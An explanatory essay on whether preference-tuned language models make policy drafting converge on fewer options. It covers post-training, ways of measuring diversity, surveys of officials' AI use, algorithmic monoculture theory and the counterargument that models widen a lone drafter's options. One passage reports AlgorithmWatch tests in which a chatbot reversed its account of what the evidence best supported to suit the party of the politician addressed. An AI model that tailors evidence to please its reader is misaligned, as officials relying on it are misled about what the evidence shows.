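# Do preference-tuned language models narrow the range of ideas in policy drafting?

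## Preference tuning, idea diversity and the use of models in policy drafting

Policy drafting is the work officials do to turn a government's wish to act on a problem into a rule, bill or ordinance. It includes listing the possible courses of action, advising on them and writing the legal text. Since about 2023, officials in many countries have done some of this work with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Most of these models have been preference-tuned, which means they were trained to be more likely to produce answers people rate highly. There is evidence that this training also makes a model's answers more alike. Some people expect that officials who consult the same few models will end up weighing the same few ideas. Others reply that a lone drafter may well consider more ideas with a model than without one, and some think public drafting should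 be fairly uniform anyway.

Suppose a city's housing department has to give the mayor options for reducing homelessness. An official starts with a list: build social housing, subsidise rents, restrict evictions, open more shelters, regulate landlords more tightly. Each entry is a policy option, a distinct course of action a government could take, however it is worded. The official then shortens the list and writes advice, typically a brief of a few pages with costs, objections and a recommendation. If the mayor agrees, lawyers and officials turn the chosen option into a draft ordinance that specifies who qualifies, what counts as an eviction and when the rules take effect.

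The harm from sameness depends on the stage of policy drafting. Nobody will recommend an option missing from the initial list unless someone thinks of it later. Late in the process, two cities can define "tenant" in identical words and still pursue quite different housing policies.

Governments already use language models in the early stages of policy drafting. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, an early 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, described Redbox, an assistant built inside the British government that summarises policy documents. At the time, Redbox had more than 1,000 users across two departments. Singapore's government had a tool, Pair Chat, that officials could use to generate ideas. The think tank expected British officials to spend more of their time curating long lists of model-generated options and correcting first drafts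 of submissions, the written advice that goes to ministers.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has so far been trained only to predict what comes next in a large amount of writing. It makes a poor assistant. If asked for ways to reduce homelessness, it may produce an answer, more questions, or the rest of an imaginary consultation document, because all of these follow similar requests in its training text.

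Post-training is everything that developers do to the model after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to produce answers like them. Preference tuning comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. The assistant then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation uses the compared answers without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With either method, developers often use another model in place of the human judges.

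Preference tuning could narrow a list of housing options. If judges mildly but consistently prefer answers about rent subsidies to answers about regulating landlords, perhaps because subsidies sound more practical, the tuning will shift probability towards subsidies. How far the shift goes, and whether it removes the rarer idea or only the rarer phrasing, is an empirical question that mathematics can help answer.

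The stages are hard to tell apart from outside because most companies release only the finished assistant. The Allen Institute for AI also released intermediate versions of its open model family, Olmo 3, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used them to follow one model through the whole process. The version that writes out its reasoning first learned from about 2.3 million worked answers, all written by two other models. It then went through direct preference optimisation on roughly 200,000 pairs, and finally through reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, with a reward for answers that passed a check. That last stage is part of post-training but isn't preference tuning in the ordinary sense, because the reward depends on the check rather than on anyone's preference. This version lost most of its variety in meaning while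 it was learning from the worked answers, before any preference tuning. A study that compares only a base model with a finished assistant therefore measures the effect of post-training as a whole, and doesn't by itself show that preference tuning caused the loss.

### Four things "narrowing" can mean

Claims that language models narrow ideas conflate several different effects. The simplest is that one model repeats itself, suggesting rent subsidies nearly every time when asked the homelessness question fifty times. Another is that different models give similar answers, so a city using one company's product gets much the same options as a city using a competitor's. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) examined both effects across more than 70 models and 100 open-ended requests, calling the first intra-model repetition and the second inter-model homogeneity.

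Repetition within one model is a different problem from similarity between models. If one model almost always proposes rent subsidies and another almost always proposes social housing, both are highly repetitive, but two cities that use different models will usually receive different advice. Repetition also does little harm to an official who asks once and gets a list of ten options. It becomes a problem when many officials put similar questions to the same model, or when one official asks again hoping for new ideas.

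Even if models all produced the same ideas, the finished policy briefs could still differ, because officials edit what a model suggests. An official might strike out half of the model's list, then add a concern tenants raised at last year's hearing and an idea of their own. Testing whether drafts converge, meaning that they become more similar than they would have been without a model, requires comparing drafts by people who use one with drafts by people who don't.

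Finally, the policies that governments adopt could converge. Even if two cities start from similar briefs, budgets, courts, elections or a mayor's views can lead them to adopt different policies. Adopted policies can also converge without language models. Housing First, which gives homeless people a permanent home before asking them to enter treatment, spread from New York to Canada and several European countries well before ChatGPT existed.

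Evidence for one of these events is therefore not evidence for the next. Most measurements so far concern the models themselves. To draw conclusions about adopted policy, a reader also has to know how officials use the models' output and what political institutions do with the result.

### How researchers measure diversity

Idea diversity is how many different ideas a set of texts contains and how evenly they are spread. Wording diversity is how much the texts vary in vocabulary and sentence structure, whatever ideas they contain. A small invented example shows how far the two can separate. Four officials each submit one line on homelessness:

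- Give low-income tenants a voucher towards their rent.
- The city would pay landlords the gap between the market price and what a poor household can afford.
- Means-tested monthly housing allowance for anyone facing eviction.
- Subsidise private leases for families below the poverty line.

All four lines propose that the city pay part of the rent, but they repeat almost no content words, so a measure that counts distinct words and phrases would rate the set as varied.

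The direct way to measure ideas is to have a person or a model label the idea in each text, then count the different labels. In this example the count is one. The weakness of this method is that the count depends on how finely the labeller divides ideas. A housing economist might count two, treating paying the landlord and paying the tenant as separate policies because they affect prices differently. Plain counts also ignore how evenly the texts are spread across ideas, so researchers often report an effective number of ideas, which is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same diversity. If three drafts propose rent subsidies and one proposes building council homes, there are two ideas, but the effective number is about 1.75.

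The other common measure needs no labels. A text embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Distance is one minus similarity. Averaging the distance over every possible pair of texts gives the mean pairwise distance, and four drafts make six pairs. Suppose that two drafts with the same idea lie 0.20 apart and two drafts with different ideas lie 0.30 apart:

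| Four drafts on homelessness | Distinct ideas | Effective number | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All propose rent subsidies | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Three propose rent subsidies, one council homes | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Each proposes something different | 4 | 4.00 | 0.30 |

The number of ideas quadruples while the distance rises by half, from a made-up 0.20 to a realistic 0.30. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, compared with about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts. Most of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Same-prompt pairs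 in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remained after the correction. These prompts were general chat requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Briefs on a single policy question share a lot of technical vocabulary, so embedding distance is probably, if anything, a worse measure of how much their ideas differ.

Real models can also become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues had versions of Olmo 3 write stories. The score for variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning version, while the mean embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On wording alone, the stories would seem to have become more diverse after post-training.

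*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) tested this directly by asking eight base models and eight post-trained ones for a one-sentence solution to poverty and homelessness, using 64 wordings of the request and 50 repetitions of each. The study extracted the key terms from all 51,200 answers and measured the distances between those terms, so that rambling by the base models would not count as diversity. The mean distance was 0.71 for the base models and 0.59 for the post-trained ones. The study also sorted the terms into 64 topics to show which ideas became more or less common, which a distance score cannot show. The odds that an answer mentioned universal basic income were about 27 times higher in the post-trained models, while the odds for reform of landlordship were about 22 times lower.

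That is a large change in what a housing official would read, though two features of the test probably made it larger. First, the post-trained models were much bigger than the base models, and in the same researchers' work on climate policy, bigger post-trained models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Second, each request was for a single solution, described as the "best", "most efficient", "most promising" or "recommended" one, whereas an official looking for options would ask for a list.

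All of these measures need a baseline. For policy drafting, it should be a human one, the range of ideas officials would have produced without a model. A base model is a convenient substitute, but departments never used one to draft policy. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with the metaphor prompt. About 80% of the answers they collected compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the figure doesn't by itself show collapse. They collected human answers in a small pilot but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Anyone collecting officials' memos today would face the same suspicion.

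### How much officials use models

In the last quarter of 2025, 43% of public-sector employees in the United States told the polling company Gallup that they used AI at least a few times a year, and 21% used it daily or several times a week. In mid-2023, only 17% had used it even occasionally, according to Makridis in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*. The current share is probably higher, since Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 32% of all American employees used AI at work at least a few times a week by August 2026, compared with a quarter of private-sector employees in late 2025. But public-sector employees include teachers and bus drivers as well as people who write briefs, and using AI may mean tidying up an email. In a smaller survey of 130 public-sector staff in Scotland, *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) also found everyday use, with an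 average trust score of 4.5 out of 10.

Interviews are more informative about how officials use the tools. *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian government bodies, held between November 2024 and January 2025. Some described using Copilot to write a first draft of a policy brief. Others used Copilot or ChatGPT to get a preliminary sense of an issue, its risks and its possible solutions, which is almost the same as the listing stage of the homelessness task. Not all of this use was authorised. One participant used ChatGPT on a personal iPad and paid for the subscription themselves.

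These interviewees mostly described using Microsoft products, and one complained that staff had Copilot but neither ChatGPT nor Claude. When staff share a single model, its tendency to repeat itself would affect many people's work at once. The interviews don't show how common any of this is. The researchers looked for people who knew about generative AI in policy work and found more through referrals, so the sample leans towards informed people. The interviews are also nearly two years old.

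Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for signs of model use in written ministerial statements from the United Kingdom and motions from the Swedish parliament. They took 1,400 texts in each language from the years before ChatGPT, had a model summarise each one, and then had a model write a full text from the summary alone. They trained a simple classifier, which adds up weights for individual words and word pairs, on the original and generated texts, and then ran it on more than 17,000 later documents.

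The check for false alarms used documents from 2021 in Britain and from the 2021–22 session in Sweden, when ministers and members of parliament almost certainly weren't using language models. When judging whole documents, the classifier wrongly flagged one text in each country. It flagged 2.1% of the British statements by early 2026 and 6.5% of the Swedish motions in the 2025–26 session. A looser test, which flags a document if any paragraph looks machine-written, flagged 15.5% in Britain, up from 2.4% in 2021, and 9.4% in Sweden, up from 1.0%. None of the documents disclosed any use of a model.

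The false alarms measured in 2021 are too few to explain the increase, but the size of the increase is uncertain. On the looser test, the British rate had already reached 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year, so part of the early rise is noise. The classifier was also trained on the output of recent models, so it may detect recent use more readily than older use. These documents are also not central to policy drafting, since Swedish motions are proposals from members of parliament and British ministerial statements usually announce something a department has already decided.

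Press releases from the US Congress are even further from policy drafting, but they show a similar change in style. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted unspaced em-dashes, which readers associate with chatbots, in 146,239 releases from 2021 to 2025. The rate held at 0.10 to 0.12 per thousand characters for four years, then jumped to 0.22 in 2025. It nearly doubled even among the 224 offices that appear in every year. Czuma had registered the analysis in advance, but one of the registered checks failed because too many releases still had a dash left over from the dateline. Later tests suggest that these dashes don't explain the jump, but Czuma treats the result as exploratory. A new Congress also took office in January 2025, bringing new staff, and dash counts alone can't show whether the increase came from their writing habits or from chatbots.

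Even a perfect detector would reveal little about ideas. One housing official might ask a model for ten ways to reduce homelessness, choose the third and write the brief unaided. The model would have shaped the policy without leaving any trace in the prose. A colleague might have an unusual plan for regulating landlords and ask a model only to polish the paragraphs. The detector would flag that brief even though every idea in it was the colleague's own. The British and Swedish classifier is an especially clear example because each machine-written text in its training set came from a summary meant to keep the key message of a human one, so the classifier learned to distinguish two wordings of much the same ideas.

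## The case that shared models narrow the ideas in policy drafts

The case for expecting narrower policy drafts rests on four premises:

1. A preference-tuned model gives a few favoured answers to a question much more often than any others.
2. Officials in many offices use the same few models, or different models that answer alike.
3. Drafters keep much of what a model gives them.
4. Governments don't consider options that nobody has written down.

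If all four are true, many governments will choose from much the same short list, and an option missing from that list will be missing nearly everywhere. This can happen even if every item on the list is sensible and each official is better informed than before. Researchers disagree about how much preference tuning causes models to favour certain answers, but the argument depends only on the finished models doing so.

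### Who makes the argument

Few people state all four premises together. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues come closest in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026. They argue that tuning suppresses answers that score badly on helpfulness and safety, and that people then use a small number of similarly tuned models to summarise issues and prepare policy materials. To link missing text to missing options, they rely on research which has found that news outlets change few minds directly but strongly influence which issues people think about. They expect fewer framings and definitions of a problem to circulate, but they don't expect models to convert everyone to one ideology.

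The draft also gives two reasons why the problem might last longer in government than elsewhere. First, companies that want models to make scientific discoveries have a commercial reason to make them more varied, but public bodies often prefer consistent, low-liability language. Second, a newspaper's slant is public, so rivals can attack it, while an official's exchange with a chatbot is private. Both reasons are plausible, but the draft doesn't test either on officials.

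Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that these models make language, perspective and reasoning more uniform. They say this starts before preference tuning, because a model that learns to predict text learns to favour common continuations over rare ones. Users then pick up the model's habits, and developers train later models on text that earlier ones wrote. They also cite Dang and colleagues, who found that writers tended to choose among a model's suggestions instead of writing their own instructions, and settled for output that was "good enough". Most of the evidence in the review comes from essays, social media posts and brainstorming, so applying it to policy drafting is an inference.

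Andrew Peterson calls a long-run version of this process knowledge collapse. If a model supplies mainstream knowledge more easily than a library or a specialist can, people look up unusual knowledge less often and may eventually forget that it exists. This is a theoretical argument about what could happen over years. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a related model of wording, in which writers adapt to a language model that may also learn from them. Whether the writers converge on one norm depends on whether they share a language model or each have a personalised one, and on whether it learns from their texts.

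AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation based in Germany and Switzerland, gives the version of this argument closest to daily government work in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* Suppose that five officials put similar questions to chatbots, get similar answers and then meet. They will seem to agree, and a minister may count five judgements where there was only one. This can happen even if nobody at the meeting wants agreement, unlike groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a drive to agree that overrides a group's appraisal of alternatives.

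AlgorithmWatch didn't measure how often this happens. Its most vivid example is the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced many of the rates, and several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked them how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the link. The formula was also simple enough that officials could have arrived at it themselves.

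There is better evidence that chatbots contribute ideas at a senior level. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day. He said he gives the chatbot his unstructured thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats this four or five times. His ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. It's unclear whether using chatbots this way narrows his thinking, because he starts from his own thoughts and the model adds to them.

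### One missing option in ten drafts

Ten cities might each write a brief on homelessness, where tighter regulation of landlords is an option worth considering. If the ten officials work independently without a model, and each leaves the option out with probability 0.6, the probability that all ten briefs omit it is 0.6^10, or about 0.006. If they instead all copy one model's list, and that list omits the option with probability 0.6, the probability that all ten briefs omit it is 0.6, about a hundred times higher.

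The average brief is no worse, though. In both cases we should expect four briefs in ten to mention landlords, so a study that graded the briefs one at a time would find no difference. The loss appears only when the briefs are compared as a set. It matters because cities learn from each other. Housing First could spread from New York only because somebody there tried it. With independent drafters, at least one city almost certainly considers regulating landlords, and the other nine can watch what happens.

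The problem remains even if the model is better than human drafters. If the shared list omits the option with probability 0.3, half the human rate, each city is less likely to miss it. But the probability that all ten cities miss it is also 0.3, about fifty times what it would be with independent human drafters.

These ratios are very sensitive to the assumptions, as a few variations show:

| How the ten cities draft | Probability that all ten omit the option |
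|---|---|
| Independently, without a model | 0.006 |
| From one model's list, but each official adds the option back with probability 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Without a model, but with a shared professional blind spot | 0.30 |
| From two unrelated models' lists, five cities each | 0.36 |
| From one model's list, with nothing added | 0.60 |

In the table's blind-spot row, the option is out of fashion half the time, and each official then omits it with probability 0.95. Otherwise each omits it with probability 0.25. The average is still 0.6, but the officials now tend to miss it together. Real officials probably resemble this row more than the first one, since they read the same reports and attend the same conferences. Sharing a model doubles the risk that all ten cities miss the option compared with this row, but multiplies it by a hundred compared with the first. If officials add even a little of their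 own to the model's list, the ten cities do better than a profession with a strong blind spot. The argument therefore depends on how much of the model's list drafters keep, and on how varied officials already were, at least as much as on the model.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that make similar errors. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a shock of that kind, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

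In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a ranking from an outside vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both firms get an identical copy. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available.

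If both firms use the vendor's ranking, the firm that hires second gets the candidate ranked second. If it used its own human evaluator instead, it would get an independent assessment of all the remaining candidates, including any the vendor had wrongly ranked near the bottom. Under several standard models of ranking error, that assessment leads to a better hire, on average, than taking the second candidate on an equally accurate shared list. The vendor's ranking therefore has to be somewhat more accurate than the human evaluator's before a firm will want to use the same ranking as its rival.

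The paradox appears around the level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the vendor would do equally well either way. Let *F* be the value a firm expects when it hires first with its own evaluator. Let *S*(vendor) be what it expects when it hires second with its own evaluator, after a rival that used the vendor, and let *S*(evaluator) be the same after a rival that used an evaluator. At the break-even point, the two firms' hires have these total values:

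- both use the vendor: *F* + *S*(vendor)
- both use their own evaluators: *F* + *S*(evaluator)

The second total is larger because a rival with a less accurate ranking tends to leave better people available. If the vendor improves very slightly, each firm will prefer the vendor whatever the other does, but they would still hire better people overall if both used their own evaluators.

Sharing an algorithm causes only a small loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. The loss was about 4% in one case with three candidates. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the expected value per firm fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing is better when the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, and it makes no difference under one common model of ranking errors.

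Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total value of their hires is at least half the best achievable, however many firms and sources there are. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value, and that for any two candidates a ranking is at least as likely to put the better one first as the worse one. The loss can be arbitrarily large if sources can violate the second condition without limit.

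### From hiring to drafting

The paradox arises because two firms can't hire the same person, a constraint that mostly doesn't apply to policy. Two cities can both subsidise rents, and if subsidies are the best option in both places, nothing is lost when they agree. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem therefore doesn't show that cities with a shared model will adopt worse policies. Their closing suggestion that any decision-makers with highly correlated evaluations will miss "hidden gems" is an extrapolation from the hiring result.

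The analogy works better inside a single brief. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a committee with two posts to fill. It can hire the top two candidates from one ranking, or hire the first and rank the rest afresh the next day. A housing official with one option on the shortlist has a similar choice between the next item on the model's list and a colleague's suggestion. Where the paper's conditions hold, the second choice is better on average if it comes from a fresh ranking that is equally accurate.

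In other respects drafting looks more vulnerable than hiring. Every firm in the hiring model sees every applicant, so a badly ranked applicant may still get a job after others are hired, but a policy option that nobody lists is never ranked and can't be chosen later. The guarantee of at least half the best value is also less reassuring for policy, because policies can do net harm. A tuned language model that regularly favors less effective ideas over landlord regulation would violate the condition on rankings.

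Unlike the vendor in the hiring model, however, a chatbot doesn't send everyone the same output. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with the sort of prompts it expected officials to write. In one, the chatbot reversed its answer about which position the evidence best supported when the brief was addressed to a politician from a different German party. The effect didn't appear in every case, and tailoring the evidence to the reader is not a desirable source of variety. But it means officials in different offices may get different answers from the same model.

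Raghavan has since become more sceptical about the dangers of monoculture, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that critics overstate the problem. They doubt that separate decision-makers make independent errors, which is why the table above includes the blind-spot row. They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom its rivals' shared algorithm overlooks. This second argument is weaker for governments, because a housing department earns no profit from an option that other cities missed and may take the blame if the option fails.

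The objection they find most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop people from trying new things. In their simulation, 1,000 people choose one after another between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks whichever has the better record so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, people stop choosing it, so its record never recovers. The population identified the better option more often when the researchers split it into groups that couldn't see each other's results.

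That result fits policy fairly well. If a model summarises the same evaluations for every city and each city picks the best-supported option, no city will try an untested housing scheme. But the simulated people never experiment on purpose, whereas governments can run pilots. The separate groups also learn more as a whole only because each person knows less, which makes separation hard to recommend to a civil service.

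### Outcome homogenisation

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) examine how shared algorithms can cause outcome homogenisation, in which the same applicants get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. A ratio of 1 means that the systems fail the same people no more often than chance would predict. Applied to policy options instead of applicants, the measure gives a ratio of about 99 for the ten cities that copy one list, because the observed share is 0.6 and the share expected by chance is about 0.006.

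Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components raise this ratio. They trained simple classifiers for tasks such as predicting credit risk or employment, either on identical training examples or on separate samples from the same source. Training on identical examples generally produced more shared failures, although the error rates were nearly the same. Accuracy figures alone would not have shown this difference, much as grades for individual briefs would not show a missing option.

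The results for shared foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks, were mixed. In tests with photographs of faces, classifiers trained from scratch were more likely to fail on the same people than classifiers adapted from one shared model. The adaptation method also affected the results for both images and text. These small classifiers were very different from today's assistants, but the finding is relevant to government tools. Britain's Redbox was built around models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Switzerland's GovGPT uses Meta's Llama. Whether two such tools share a model or use differently named ones doesn't determine whether they fail in the same places.

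Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared hiring algorithm needn't leave more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without under any system, and the algorithm affects only which ten. That is a good answer for hiring, but policy drafting has no fixed number of options to fill. If ten cities each consider five options, they could cover as few as five different options between them or as many as fifty. An omitted option, unlike a rejected applicant, also has no interests of its own, so the people with a grievance are the tenants it would have helped in cities where no brief mentioned it.

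### Whether different companies' models answer alike

One government can easily use several companies' models. Redbox had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025, but by October the British government was winding it down. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Cabinet Office was replacing it with Google's Gemini, that the Ministry of Justice had arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants, and that many departments had Microsoft's Copilot. If those models fail independently, using several of them already gives some protection.

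*Artificial Hivemind* is the main evidence that different language models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues took 100 requests from a public collection of real chats and had each model answer each one 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. The average similarity among a single model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, scored 0.81 and sometimes produced the same phrases in advertising copy for a phone case.

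The lower end of that range is about the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, so some pairs of models are barely more alike than one would expect from the shared question. The shared question alone is less likely to explain the upper end. Switching companies therefore seems to bring some variety, though less than the number of brands would suggest. None of this was measured on policy options.

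Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which models supposedly produced just two metaphors for time, a river and a weaver. In the original team's answers from 43 models, 90.2% used the river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were spread over many rarer comparisons. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 answers, 132 listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those lists. Officials who ask for a list of options may therefore see much more variety than those who ask for a single recommendation. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics the researchers tested.

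Researchers have separately tested whether models make the same mistakes on exam questions. Kim and colleagues (2025) and Goel and colleagues (2025) found more agreement than the models' accuracy alone would predict. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined this using answers from 72 models on one set of questions and 451 models on a harder set. They accounted for the difficulty of each question, since two students may both fail the hardest ones without copying from each other. Much of the excess agreement then disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

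This correction can go too far, because the researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between them looked like noise, and it emerged only as they added other companies' models. In the larger set, the models clustered by developer, which they take as evidence of some real monoculture. The ambiguity is worse in policy drafting, because there is no answer key. If no model suggests regulating landlords, the models might share a blind spot, or they might all rate the idea as poor.

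The only one of these comparisons to use policy texts found marked differences between companies. In a Tech Policy Press article, *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the same instructions for scoring documents on five dimensions, including national security, civil rights and antitrust. They used 91 model policies, then checked the pattern on 883 other documents about AI governance. Grok put more than 80% of the weight on a single dimension over a third of the time. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise that a policy had several goals. DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese models, behaved more like Grok.

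This is good evidence against the idea that all models are interchangeable, but it only partly addresses the worry about shared lists. ChatGPT and Claude resembled each other, so a department that replaced one with the other might gain little. The models were also reading finished texts rather than proposing options. In one of the article's examples, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all treated a Biden-era rule on access to American AI as a national security document when Carvão and colleagues simply asked what it was about. Differences emerged only with a detailed checklist of the kind a trained analyst would use. An official's request for "options to reduce homelessness" is much closer to the simple question.

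How officials divide the work with a model may matter as much as which company supplies it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined programmers in contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The choices they left to the model, mostly technical conventions, converged on common defaults. The choices they made themselves stayed diverse, including their strategies for solving the problem. An official who lists the options and asks a model to format them is in a similar position, but if the official asks the model for the list, the options themselves may converge.

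## The case that models widen the options a drafter considers

An official who has one afternoon to brief the mayor on homelessness will probably consider two or three options, such as keeping the current programme, enlarging it slightly, or copying what a neighbouring city announced last month. A chatbot can list ten in under a minute. If the list includes tighter regulation of landlords, the official has to decide whether to include an option that might otherwise never have come up. The official gains that option even if nine other cities got the same list.

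The argument that models widen a drafter's options starts from doubt that officials in different cities ever drafted policy independently. If officials without a shared model would be hurried, stop looking early and borrow heavily, then a model that gives everyone the same fairly good list of options improves most briefs, especially in departments with few staff. The strength of this argument depends first on how officials drafted policy before they had models.

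### How officials search for options

Social scientists described the hurried official long before ChatGPT. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator in charge of inflation policy. A textbook administrator would rank every relevant social value, then outline and compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to removing all public controls. A more realistic one would try to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals such as full employment, and disregard most other values. The University of Utah's student summary of the essay, *"Muddling Through"?*, lists the neglect of "important alternative potential policies" among the features of the realistic method. Political scientists use the term "incrementalism" for the resulting habit of comparing only small departures from current policy.

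Lindblom thought it was partly sensible for officials to consider only small changes. In a passage reprinted in *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012), he argued that they do so to keep their work relevant as well as to simplify it, because democracies rarely change policy in any other way. A list of ten options is less useful than it seems if no mayor would consider seven of them.

In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Herbert Simon said that decision-makers rarely start with a full set of alternatives, so they have to search for them. They have some idea of how good an option needs to be, and they end the search by choosing the first one that meets that standard, which Simon called satisficing.

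People's jobs also affect what they look for. In the 1930s Simon studied two agencies that jointly managed Milwaukee's playgrounds. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space to maintain, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children play with adult help. They argued constantly about how to divide the money. Similarly, a housing official might consider only housing programmes and never get to addiction treatment, which a health official might list first. A model trained on the writing of both professions could easily mention housing programmes and addiction treatment together.

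But a model can also shorten the search when an official satisfices, or stops at the first option that is good enough. Suppose each option that occurs to the official has a 40% chance of being good enough. The official will then consider 2.5 options on average. If a chatbot's suggestions, taken one at a time, are good enough 80% of the time, the average falls to 1.25. The official gets a better option but considers fewer. Simon also noted that people raise their standards when good alternatives are plentiful. If the chatbot's suggestions raise the official's standards so much that only one in ten is good enough, the average rises to ten. Asking for a list prevents some of the narrowing, provided that the official reads past the first acceptable entry.

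Neither Lindblom nor Simon counted the options in officials' briefs, and much of the fieldwork Simon described took place in companies. "Two or three" is therefore a plausible guess at how many options drafters consider without a model.

### Copying between governments

There is much better evidence that governments borrow from each other. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies over seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, the best predictors of whether a state would adopt a policy were whether nearby states had already done so and how similar their voters' preferences were. Since 2000, party alignment has been the strongest predictor, and policies have spread faster. States with similar voters may sometimes adopt the same policies because they want the same things, not because they are short of ideas.

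Sometimes legislators copy the text as well as the idea. In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, USA Today and the Arizona Republic published a two-year investigation of model bills, which companies, industry groups and think tanks write for legislators to introduce as their own. The two newspapers compared known model bills with nearly a million bills from Congress and all 50 states. They found at least 10,000 bills, introduced over eight years, that were almost entirely copied from model bills. More than 2,100 of these became law. One model bill, to give terminally ill patients access to experimental drugs, passed in 41 states.

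Those 10,000 bills are only about 1% of the total, but the true share of copied bills is higher, because the software could only detect nearly verbatim copies of model bills that the journalists already had. It missed bills that reworded the same idea. The director of the nonpartisan office that drafts bills for Pennsylvania's legislature said that his staff also frequently copy from model legislation, though the legislator decides whether to use the result. When reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, 20 said they didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill themselves.

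In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray compared the text of bills on 12 policies that spread across the states between 1982 and 2014. They found that less professional legislatures copied more of their text from earlier adopters, most likely because they lacked money for staff. A tool that drafts quickly could help these legislatures most, but they also have the fewest people to question what it produces.

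Copying may make laws less effective too. Jansa told Route Fifty (2022), a news site about state and local government, that copied laws on vaping, bullying and organ donation were about 12% less successful, but that even a copied law gets a state most of the way to its goal. Copying may not explain the whole difference, since a state with too few staff to write its own law may also have too few to carry it out well.

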